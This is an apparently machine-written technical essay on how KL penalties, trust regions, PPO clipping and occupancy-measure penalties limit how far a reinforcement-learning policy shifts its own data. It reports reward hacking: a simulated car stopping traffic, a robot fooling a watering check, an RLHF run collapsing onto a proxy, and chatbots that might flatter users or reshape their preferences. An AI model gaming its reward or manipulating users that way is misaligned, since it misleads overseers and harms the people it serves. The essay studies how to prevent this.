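# KL penalties and trust regions as limits on how far a policy can shift its own data

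## How does a policy change its own data, and which limits are meant to slow this?

Self-induced shift is a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call it auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, where distributional shift means a change over time in the data a system meets. They start from the example of a news recommender that chooses the top story for each visitor to a site and is judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve, or because readers with varied tastes leave and those who stay click on the same kind of article every day, which makes clicks easier to predict. For contrast, they describe a crash predictor trained only on summer data that then meets snowy roads, a shift the predictor did not cause.

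Much of machine learning assumes that every example is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. This rules out self-induced shift, in which a model's predictions affect the examples it sees later. A recommender can violate the assumption in at least two ways. It can change the mix of visitors. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which may look like an improvement in the click statistics. It can also change a given visitor's interests, since people who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more credible afterwards.

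Self-induced shift can be useful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers avoid the predicted crash and the data contain fewer crashes, as intended. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward, designers normally want the system to change the situations it encounters. A walking robot, for example, should spend less time on the floor. The size of a shift therefore does not show whether it is harmful, and a limit on size restricts helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

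### Visitation shift and response shift

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the situation is the text so far. A policy can change its data with or without changing the world around it.

In visitation shift, a policy acts differently and so reaches different situations, even though the rules of its environment stay the same. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven Atari games from screen pixels. They point out that while moving left has the highest estimated value, the training samples come mostly from the left-hand side, and that the samples switch sides when moving right comes out best instead. They worried about feedback loops in which the network settles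 on a poor strategy or its parameters diverge. To counter this, they stored the last million frames and drew training samples from them at random, so that each update averaged over many past versions of the policy.

Response shift occurs when a policy's actions change users, labellers, other agents or the environment. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. Flattering answers earn good ratings, so the next version flatters more. After some months, users expect flattery and give the same plain answer a lower rating than they once would have. Krueger and colleagues raise the possibility that any policy trained on human feedback could improve its performance by altering people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

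Whether a change counts as visitation shift or response shift depends on what the designer includes in the description of a situation. If the description includes the user's current tastes, and a fixed rule governs how tastes change, then a user with altered tastes is another situation for the policy to visit. Krueger and colleagues model their simulated news site this way, with the loyalty and interests of each type of user included in the state. Chatbot designers usually have no such description. They draw prompts from a fixed collection and treat the people who rate the answers as unchanging, so their model, and any theorem that rests on it, doesn't cover changes in those people.

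### Training on human feedback

Both kinds of shift can occur in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on goals that are hard to write as a formula. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They collected pairs of summaries, some of them from the current policy, and paid labellers to pick the better summary in each pair. They then trained a reward model, a second network that scores a summary of a given post, so that the difference between two scores predicts which summary people will prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries that score highly. The cycle can repeat, with labellers comparing new samples from the improved policy.

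The reward model's score is a proxy reward, the number that training optimises. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, here a good summary, and the two can differ. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had this problem a year earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labellers rated the results highly, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

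In RLHF, visitation shift causes a problem for the reward model, which is trained on texts from an earlier policy. Once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of text it has not seen. Ziegler and colleagues tried to fix this by collecting labels on new samples from the current policy during training and retraining the reward model 19 times. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's texts. On simpler tasks, which involved continuing a passage in a given style, the new labels made no clear difference.

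### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A limit on how far a policy may move needs a measure of distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1. For a finite list of outcomes, one adds up the absolute differences in probability and halves the sum. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average of log-ratios. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the policy it departs from,

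KL(π, π₀) = the average of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Practitioners like it partly because it is easy to estimate. They sample a text from the current model, add up the log-probabilities that each of the two models gives to its tokens, and subtract one total from the other, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models after pretraining.

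A coin shows how the two measures relate. Let the old policy produce heads with probability 0.5, and let training raise this to 0.7. The total variation distance is 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.2355 − 0.1532, which comes to 0.082 nats. Pinsker's inequality connects them, in the form that *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) gives:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

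For the coin the right-hand side is √0.041, or 0.203, barely above the true 0.2.

Pinsker's inequality is not always so tight. Suppose instead that training raises an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.201. The total variation distance is again 0.2, but the KL divergence is now 0.89 nats, so the inequality only guarantees that the distance is at most 0.67. KL divergence grows large when a very rare action becomes likely, and it is infinite if the old policy gave the action zero probability. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but the reverse is not true.

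KL divergence also adds up along a sequence. Over ten independent flips of the coin that went from 0.5 to 0.7, it reaches 0.82 nats. The total variation distance between the two distributions over ten-flip sequences is 0.48, below the Pinsker bound of 0.64. A language model's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so a modest change at each token can make whole answers from the old and new policies easy to tell apart.

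KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. In the fair-coin example, swapping them changes it from 0.082 to 0.087 nats. Pinsker's inequality holds in either order, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on this to carry a guarantee from one order to the other. The main theorem about small policy updates is stated in terms of total variation, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to justify a limit on KL divergence instead.

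### Step limits and reference limits

Developers use two kinds of limits on a policy's movement. A step limit restricts how far each update can move the policy, measured from the policy just before that update. A reference limit restricts the policy's total displacement from a fixed reference policy, often the model before reinforcement learning.

A step limit of 0.01 nats lets a fair coin move from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.57 in one update. Repeated updates within this limit can take it to 0.9, which is 0.37 nats from where it began. A reference limit of 0.082 nats stops it at 0.7 however many updates there are.

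The best-known step limit is the trust region. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it as the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the situations the current policy visits, is at most a set limit δ. Clipping has the same aim but takes less computation. It removes the incentive to push an action's probability too far from its old value. A small learning rate also helps keep each step small. RLHF commonly combines a step limit with a reference limit. For example, Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both updated their policies with a clipping method and penalized divergence from the model they had started with.

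That charge is a penalty, and a penalty behaves differently from a hard cap. A cap rules out every policy beyond a set divergence. A penalty lets the policy go anywhere at a price. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard form, in which training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where E[r] is the average proxy reward and β is the price of one nat.

Under this objective, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a coin earns a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and β is 1.18, the optimal probability of heads is 0.7 and the divergence is again 0.082 nats. Doubling the reward for heads while keeping β fixed moves the optimum to 0.84 and roughly triples the divergence, to 0.26 nats. A cap of 0.082 nats would have held the probability at 0.7 in both cases. The divergence that a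 penalty allows in practice therefore grows with the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% at a time to reach it. This makes the penalty act more like a cap, though the policy can still exceed the target while β adjusts.

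### What the limits were for

Step limits arose from concern about unreliable updates. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, considered a learner that estimates the value of each action and then switches, in every situation, to the action that looks best. Errors in the estimates can make the resulting policy considerably worse than the old one. Kakade and Langford instead proposed a mixture that follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and the one that looks better with probability α. They showed that a small enough α guarantees improvement if the policy being mixed in chooses better actions, on average, in the situations the old policy visits.

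In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the guarantee from mixtures to policies in general. Their method predicts a new policy's performance from data that the old policy gathered. It weights each situation by how often the old policy reached it, so the prediction leaves out visitation shift. This omission does not matter when the policy changes very little, but it can ruin the prediction when the change is large, so the method needs a limit on the step. Visitation shift was therefore part of the reasoning behind trust regions from the start, but as a source of error in an estimate. The limit was not meant to keep the agent from reaching new situations, which a better policy usually has to do.

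Their theory called for a penalty, but the coefficient it recommended would have made the steps very small, so they capped the average divergence instead. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed clipping as a simpler way to prevent updates so large that they wreck the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, training averaged −0.39 with no limit and 0.82 with clipping at its best setting. The first average is negative because of one task, in which the unrestricted policy ended up far worse than random.

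Lambert traces reference limits to 2017 work on dialogue agents, before anyone applied RLHF to large language models. Stiennon and colleagues say their KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where they asked labellers to judge only style. The more recent textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the limit by the reward model's errors, which a policy may exploit if it maximises only the learned score.

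Here too, the designers were concerned about a shift between the policy's texts and the reward model's training set. The penalty apparently did not close that gap entirely, since those summarisation runs also used the penalty and there was still a 71% preference for retrained reward models.

None of these purposes concerns the policy's influence on people, and the RLHF objective doesn't measure that influence either. The prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the labellers' judgements enter through a reward model that stays fixed between retrainings. The KL term compares the probabilities of answers. If users began to ask different questions or prefer different answers, no term in the objective would reflect the change.

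Reference limits are also becoming less common. Lambert reports that several recent training recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. Their developers worry more about the gap between the policy that generated a batch of samples and the policy now learning from it, and they control that gap with step limits. These recipes don't explicitly limit the total distance from the starting model.

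Trust regions may limit how far a policy shifts its own data, even if they were designed for another purpose. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that by bounding the size of the update, trust-region methods also limit how much the situations the policy meets can change. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) likewise proves a bound showing that similar policies produce similar distributions over situations. The proof assumes that the environment's rules are fixed, which is true of an Atari game but may not be true of a chatbot's users. Two chatbots that differ slightly in every answer could, over a year, leave their users expecting quite different things, and the two policies might then produce quite different data.

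## In a fixed environment, how much can the data shift if the policy stays close?

Visitation shift can build up over a run, because a different action may lead to a different situation and the policy continues from there. A small change in behaviour can therefore cause a large change in the data. Theorems bound this growth, but the bounds are loose at commonly used settings, and simple examples show that large shifts do occur.

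### Measuring where a policy goes

Theorists usually model a fixed environment as a Markov decision process. A starting distribution gives the first situation, and a rule that never changes gives the probability of each next situation from the current situation and action. Later steps usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, step t has weight γ^t, and the discounted state distribution is

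d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ·P(s₁ = s) + γ²·P(s₂ = s) + …],

where P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the policy is in situation s after one step, and so on. One can picture a run that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, with d as the distribution of the place where it ends. At γ = 0.99, such a run lasts about 100 steps.

This distribution is one kind of occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each situation (or each pair of situation and action). The theorems compare two policies by the L1 distance between their distributions. This distance is twice the total variation distance, so it is at most 2, and it equals 2 when the policies never visit the same situation.

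### From mixtures to policies in general

In the mixture that Kakade and Langford proposed, α is the chance of following the other, seemingly better policy at any step. The chance that the mixture has taken no action from that policy before step t is (1 − α)^t. Until it does, its situations have the same distribution as the old policy's, so at step t the two distributions differ by at most 1 − (1 − α)^t in total variation. Averaging over steps with the discount weights gives a limit of

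αγ / (1 − γ(1 − α)).

For α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 0.50. A policy that follows the old one 99% of the time may spend half its discounted time in situations the old one never reaches.

Kakade and Langford's guarantee of improvement subtracts a penalty proportional to this shift. They used it to derive a step size, α = (1 − γ)A / 4R, where R is the largest possible reward and A is the average advantage of the proposed policy's actions, meaning how much better they are than the old policy's usual behaviour. If A is a tenth of R and γ is 0.99, then α is 0.00025 and the distribution of situations shifts by at most 0.024 in total variation. Since A cannot exceed R, their rule always keeps the shift below 0.25. The rule does limit self-induced shift, but its steps are tiny and it is hard to apply to neural networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version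 of this method, or of a later extension, yet keeps the guarantee at every step when using function approximation.

Schulman and colleagues extended the argument to any two policies. Suppose the policies' action probabilities differ by at most α in total variation in every situation. One can then run them side by side with shared random numbers so they choose the same action at each step with probability at least 1 − α. They follow the same trajectory until they first choose different actions, and the arithmetic is the same as for the mixture.

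This version needs α to be the largest difference in any situation, including ones the policy almost never reaches. An algorithm cannot check them all, so trust region policy optimization (TRPO) uses the average over the situations the old policy visits. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the average worked about as well as the maximum, but their theorem did not cover the average. They had set aside the theorem's penalty as too strict. It was 4εγ/(1 − γ)² per nat, where ε is the largest advantage of any action, or 39,600ε at γ = 0.99.

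### The occupancy bound

Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel supplied a theorem for the average in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Write d for the old policy's discounted state distribution and d′ for the new policy's. Let D be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations the old policy visits. Then

‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)] × D.

The proof compares two tables, P and P′, which hold the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under the old and new policies. The discounted series for d sums to (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹μ, where μ is the starting distribution and I is the identity matrix. Writing the same expression for d′ and subtracting gives

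d′ − d = γ (I − γP′)⁻¹ (P′ − P) d.

The right-hand side is easiest to read from right to left. It starts with d, the old policy's situations. Multiplying by P′ − P gives the change from taking one step under the new policy instead of the old one. Multiplying by the inverse matrix then adds up the effects of that change on all later steps under the new policy.

The environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so the next situations can differ only as much as the actions do, and the L1 size of the one-step difference is at most 2D. Later steps cannot enlarge this difference, so adding up their discounted effects multiplies it by at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the leading γ gives the bound, 2γD/(1 − γ).

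The proof needs a fixed environment for its one-step part. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021) applies the same identity to a real environment and a learned model of it with different rules. The difference between the tables then includes the change in rules as well as the change in actions, so it can be large even if the two policies are identical.

No smaller factor would work in every environment. For example, if the old policy never leaves a room, and the new one leaves with probability ε at each step and cannot return, the true shift is 2γε/(1 − γ + γε). For very small ε, this almost equals the bound, 2γε/(1 − γ).

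As γ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. *ACPO* (2023) gives a bound for the undiscounted case, but it assumes an ergodic environment, which roughly means that the policy keeps returning to every situation and its long-run behavior does not depend on where it started. The room example shows why some such assumption is necessary. If the old policy never leaves the room and the new one leaves with a probability of one in a million per step, the new policy eventually spends all its time outside.

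### What the numbers allow

Trust regions limit KL divergence, but the occupancy bound uses total variation, so the KL limit must be converted. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in each state by √(KL / 2). Since the average of square roots cannot exceed the square root of the average, mean total variation is at most √(mean KL / 2). *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* makes the same conversion for the reversed order, KL(old, new), which TRPO uses.

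At γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198. A mean KL of 0.01 nats allows a mean total variation of up to 0.071, so the bound on the L1 distance is 198 × 0.071, or about 14. The L1 distance can't exceed 2, so this bound rules nothing out. Guaranteeing an L1 distance of at most 0.2 this way would require a mean KL of about 0.000002 nats.

A longer horizon also weakens the performance guarantee. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization*, an update within a KL limit of δ may lower the total discounted reward by up to √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any situation. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,400ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out no possible loss once ε passes about 0.07.

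Mathematically, then, trust regions also bound changes in state distributions, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* claims. Whether the bound is tight enough to be useful depends on the horizon and how far the policy is allowed to change.

### A corridor with an exit

A loose bound doesn't prove that large shifts happen, since the true shift could be far smaller. Consider a robot that patrols a corridor and can leave through a door that locks behind it. The old policy leaves with probability 0.001 at each step, and training raises this to 0.01. The KL divergence in the corridor is

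0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 nats per step.

The old policy leaves within 200 steps with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, while the new policy does so with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Most of the new policy's runs therefore produce data from beyond the door, which the old policy rarely reached.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the corridor falls from 91% to 50%, an L1 shift of 0.81. The occupancy bound on this shift is 1.62 when computed from the true total variation, which is 0.009 per step in the corridor, and 15.8 when computed from the KL divergence alone. Most of the gap between 15.8 and the actual shift comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is loose for rare actions and would allow a total variation of 0.08 per step.

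### Per-step and whole-run divergence

The chain rule for KL divergence describes the corridor better. The divergence between the new and old policies' distributions over whole runs equals the sum of their per-step action divergences, averaged over the new policy's runs. The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the log-ratio, so they cancel when the environment is fixed.

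Over 200 steps, the new policy spends 87 steps in the corridor on average, so the total KL divergence for the run is 1.22 nats. Whether the robot has left the corridor accounts for 1.11 nats of that total. A limit on the total would catch the shift, but a limit of 0.01 nats on the average step would not, because the new policy averages only 0.006 nats per step.

The chain rule also gives a tighter bound on the discounted distributions. Let K be the mean KL per step, with the average taken over the visits of the policy named first, as in TRPO's KL(old, new) over the old policy's visits. A run that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step has a total divergence of at most γK/(1 − γ) by the time it ends. The place where it ends cannot differ by more than the whole run does, so Pinsker's inequality gives

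‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ √[2γK / (1 − γ)].

For the corridor, with KL(new, old) taken over the new policy's visits, this comes to 1.18, much closer to the true value of 0.81. The table compares the two ways to derive a limit on shift from a limit on KL.

| Discount factor | L1 bound at 0.01 nats, through mean total variation | L1 bound at 0.01 nats, through the chain rule | Mean KL that guarantees a shift of 0.2, through mean total variation | The same, through the chain rule |
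|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 0.00025 | 0.0022 |
| 0.99 | 14.0 | 1.41 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.995 | 28.1 | 1.99 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 141 | 4.47 | 0.00000002 | 0.00002 |

At γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01 nats, the tighter bound is no longer vacuous but still allows 70% of the discounted visits to move elsewhere. A guarantee of 0.2 requires a limit fifty times smaller.

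Settings used in practice fall on both sides of this threshold. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies in four simulated tasks with a discount factor of 0.99 and KL targets between 0.001 and 0.02 nats per update. If the algorithm keeps to its target, the chain-rule bound for one update ranges from 0.44 to 1.99. The shifts from successive updates can add up.

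For a language model, each token is a step. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL divergence adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to 2.2, which has no effect because total variation can't exceed 1. A sharper inequality by Bretagnolle and Huber, total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives 0.99998, which is no practical limit either.

A divergence of 10 nats can come entirely from a few answers that the reference almost never gives, but it can also mean that nearly every answer is different. For example, if each token were a coin flip and training raised the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.57, the divergence would be about 0.01 nats per flip, or about 10 nats over 1,000 flips. The expected number of heads would rise from 500 to 570, more than four standard deviations. The total variation distance between the two distributions over sequences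 would be about 0.97, so someone who counted the heads could nearly always tell which policy had produced a sequence. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1 over whole answers of this length, the limit would have to be 0.00002 nats per token.

The usual RLHF penalty sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, so it counts all 10 nats, while a clipping rule that treats each token separately does not. For single answers, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the sum of token divergences equals the KL divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof relies on only one sequence of tokens leading to any given text. An RLHF penalty on the whole answer therefore already limits how far occupancy can shift, as long as the prompts stay the same.

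Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ for models that hold longer conversations or use tools. If a situation is defined as the full transcript and the other party's replies follow a fixed rule, the reply probabilities cancel as they did in the corridor, and the two measures should still agree. They differ when many transcripts lead to the same situation. For example, two coding agents might type quite different commands but leave a project's files in the same state. The action divergence is then larger than the difference in the files, and penalizing it discourages differences that don't affect the outcome.

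### Limiting the occupancy measure itself

Since the aim is to limit where a policy goes, one could penalise the change in its occupancy measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues propose this as a way to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy that trains on a proxy reward ends up with less true reward than the base policy it started from. (The base policy plays the part of a reference policy.)

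One example is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy sets insulin doses. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy is close to it in every decision, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action probabilities stays small because the doses change so little, whereas a penalty on occupancy grows as the glucose levels shift.

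They also prove that, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL, a penalty on the average action divergence cannot guarantee safety in general, however the designer scales it. Their counterexample resembles the corridor. The base policy leaves one situation with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy doubles that probability. At γ = 0.99, the doubling produces a KL divergence of 0.004 nats per step, and for runs that start in this situation the discounted share of time there falls from a half to about a third. At γ = 0.999, the divergence is ten times smaller, but the share falls by about as much. For any penalty scale the designer chooses, there is some γ at which the change gains more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty, although it lowers the true reward. The counterexample depends on averaging the divergence over steps, because the total over a run does not shrink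 in this way as γ approaches 1.

For occupancies they obtain a positive result. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a reward model with a small average error on the base policy's data meets this condition. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

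true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's for each situation-action pair, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125.

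They prefer chi-squared to KL divergence partly because it comes out of this proof and partly because it increases more when the new policy often visits situations that were rare under the base policy. Suppose the base policy visits a situation once in 10,000 steps and the new policy visits it once in 10. That situation adds about 0.7 to the KL divergence and about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. The proxy is least reliable in such situations, because the correlation gives almost no information about situations the base policy hardly ever visited.

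If the new policy visits any situation that the base policy never does, chi-squared is infinite and the theorem no longer provides a guarantee, even if the new situation is an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which a policy could raise both rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In such cases the penalty can still prevent harm, but the theorem can't be used to prove any benefit.

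### How occupancy penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the diabetes simulator and four other environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car learned to stop on a slip road so that motorway traffic could keep flowing, which left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political downside of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler and see every tomato plant as watered. The RLHF test used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

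The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancies | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
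| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The glucose result is the clearest evidence for the argument. The action penalty prevented the collapse but did not improve on the base policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward. In the traffic task, the two kinds of penalty performed similarly. In the pandemic task, every penalised policy performed far worse than the one trained on the true reward, which suggests that staying close to the base policy also prevented much of the useful change.

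In RLHF, action and occupancy divergences are the same, so that row compares only KL with chi-squared. The average scores are close, but the KL runs varied more. Another language model compared each trained policy's answers with the base policy's, and the trained policy's win rate ranged from 12% to 54% across the five KL runs and from 52% to 54% across the five chi-squared runs. One KL run had collapsed into reward hacking.

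The results depend on the type of penalty and its strength, which a designer would have to choose without seeing the true reward. In the traffic task, a chi-squared penalty on situations alone scored −2.18, worse than either action penalty. With the penalty on situations and actions together, a coefficient of 0.00004 gave −1.15 with little variation between runs. At half that strength, the median was still −1.35, but the standard deviation was 30, so some runs evidently hacked the proxy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues find that occupancy penalties work over a wider range of strengths than action penalties.

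### Why occupancies are hard to estimate

An action divergence is easy to compute because a policy network outputs the probability of every action. The probability of reaching a situation is harder to compute because it depends on the environment and all the earlier actions, and no network outputs it. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancies with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. If trained perfectly, the discriminator outputs the logarithm of that ratio. In each round of training, they collect runs from both policies, update the discriminator, subtract a penalty based on its output from the proxy reward, and update the policy.

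In the glucose task, they compared the discriminator's output with the correct log-ratios and found that the two matched well. But the chi-squared penalty exponentiates this output, so a small error can become very large. To keep training stable, they capped the penalty on any single step and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Both measures reduce the influence of rare situations, even though they chose chi-squared mainly because of those situations.

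Limited samples cause a related problem. Each batch in the grid world contained 3,000 steps, so if steps were independent, about 74% of batches would miss a situation that the base policy visits once in 10,000 steps. The discriminator then has little to distinguish a rare situation from one that the base policy never reaches, though the two cases are very different in the theorem.

The discriminator also compares only the features its designers give it. In the glucose task, these include the patient's glucose history, so the penalty can respond to changes in the patient's condition. If a chatbot's discriminator received only transcripts, it could detect a change in what people write, but not a change in their beliefs or tastes that had not yet affected the conversation.

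## Do clipping, penalties and small steps keep the policy as close as intended?

The occupancy bound assumes a known distance between two policies. A training algorithm has to keep the policy within that distance using a finite batch of samples and a network whose parameters affect every situation at once. TRPO comes close to enforcing its nominal limit, but that limit applies only to the average distance across situations. Clipping restrains the policy but often lets it leave the clipping range. The effect of a KL penalty depends on its implementation, and one natural implementation doesn't restrain the policy at all.

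### The trust region in practice

Besides replacing the theorem's maximum divergence with an average, TRPO plans each step with a quadratic approximation of the divergence, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). For a small change Δ in the network's parameters, the approximation is

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where the matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. If g is the gradient of the estimated gain, the best step within the limit δ is

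Δ = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) × H⁻¹g.

The approximation can fail badly for rare actions. Suppose the parameter is an action's log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. For the coin that moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the approximation gives 0.090 nats, close to the true value of 0.082. For an action that rises from 0.001 to 0.201, it gives 0.015 nats, but the true value is 0.89. TRPO therefore calculates the actual average divergence on its batch before accepting a step, and shortens the step until it meets the limit.

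Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, point out that TRPO's formula always goes to the edge of the allowed region. In practice, TRPO tries the largest step it can, but the theory guarantees improvement only for small steps.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the divergence between successive policies on Humanoid, a task in which a simulated body learns to walk. TRPO held the average divergence to its bound of 0.07 nats, and the average was much the same on situations and actions kept out of training. However, an average of 0.07 nats over 1,000 situations could come from a divergence of 7 nats in ten of them and zero in the rest.

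### How clipping works

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an action's estimated advantage A and the ratio r of its new probability to its old one. Training maximises the average of

min[r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A]

over the sampled actions. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

The old policy collects the batch, so every ratio r starts at 1. If A is positive, the gradient raises the action's probability. Once r passes 1.2, the smaller of the two terms is the constant 1.2·A, and the sample contributes no further gradient. If A is negative, the sample stops contributing once r falls below 0.8.

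The minimum matters when a ratio has moved in the wrong direction. For example, updates for other samples may have pushed a good action's ratio below 0.8. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, so the gradient can still push the ratio back up. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried PPO without the minimum, and training failed on all their simulated robotics tasks.

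Once a sample's ratio leaves the clipping range, clipping stops that sample from pushing the ratio further out, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. A sample at r = 1.19 still contributes its full gradient, and the next step may carry it well past 1.2. The first step on each batch is unclipped, because all the ratios are 1. If a developer makes only one update per batch, clipping never acts, and the size of the update depends only on the gradient and the optimiser's settings.

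Other samples can also push a ratio further out after its own gradient has vanished, because all situations share the same parameters. Wang, He and colleagues prove that this happens, for a small enough step, whenever the overall gradient points in a direction that moves the clipped ratio outwards. The condition held for 25% to 45% of the million samples they checked, depending on the task. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, makes this outward movement more likely.

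The clipping rule uses only the probability ratio of the action that the old policy sampled. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, and the batch contains the first. An update that leaves the first token's probability unchanged and swaps the other two gives a ratio of exactly 1, even though the total variation distance between the policies is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 4.3 nats. KL(old‖new), the form that Wang, He and colleagues use, has no upper limit, because the new policy may give an unsampled action a probability of zero. Another sample from the same context might reveal the change, but long contexts rarely repeat within a batch.

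### How far real updates leave the range

Measurements show that PPO lets some actions' ratios leave the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If every ratio stayed in that range, the total variation distance in any situation could not exceed 0.1, and the KL divergence could not exceed 0.02 nats. In Wang, He and colleagues' robotics experiments, the largest ratio in an update exceeded 4 on all the tasks. On three of them (Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d), more than 30% of the sampled ratios were outside the range at the end of an update. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping cap on Humanoid, but the average KL divergence stayed low compared with TRPO's bound of 0.07 nats.

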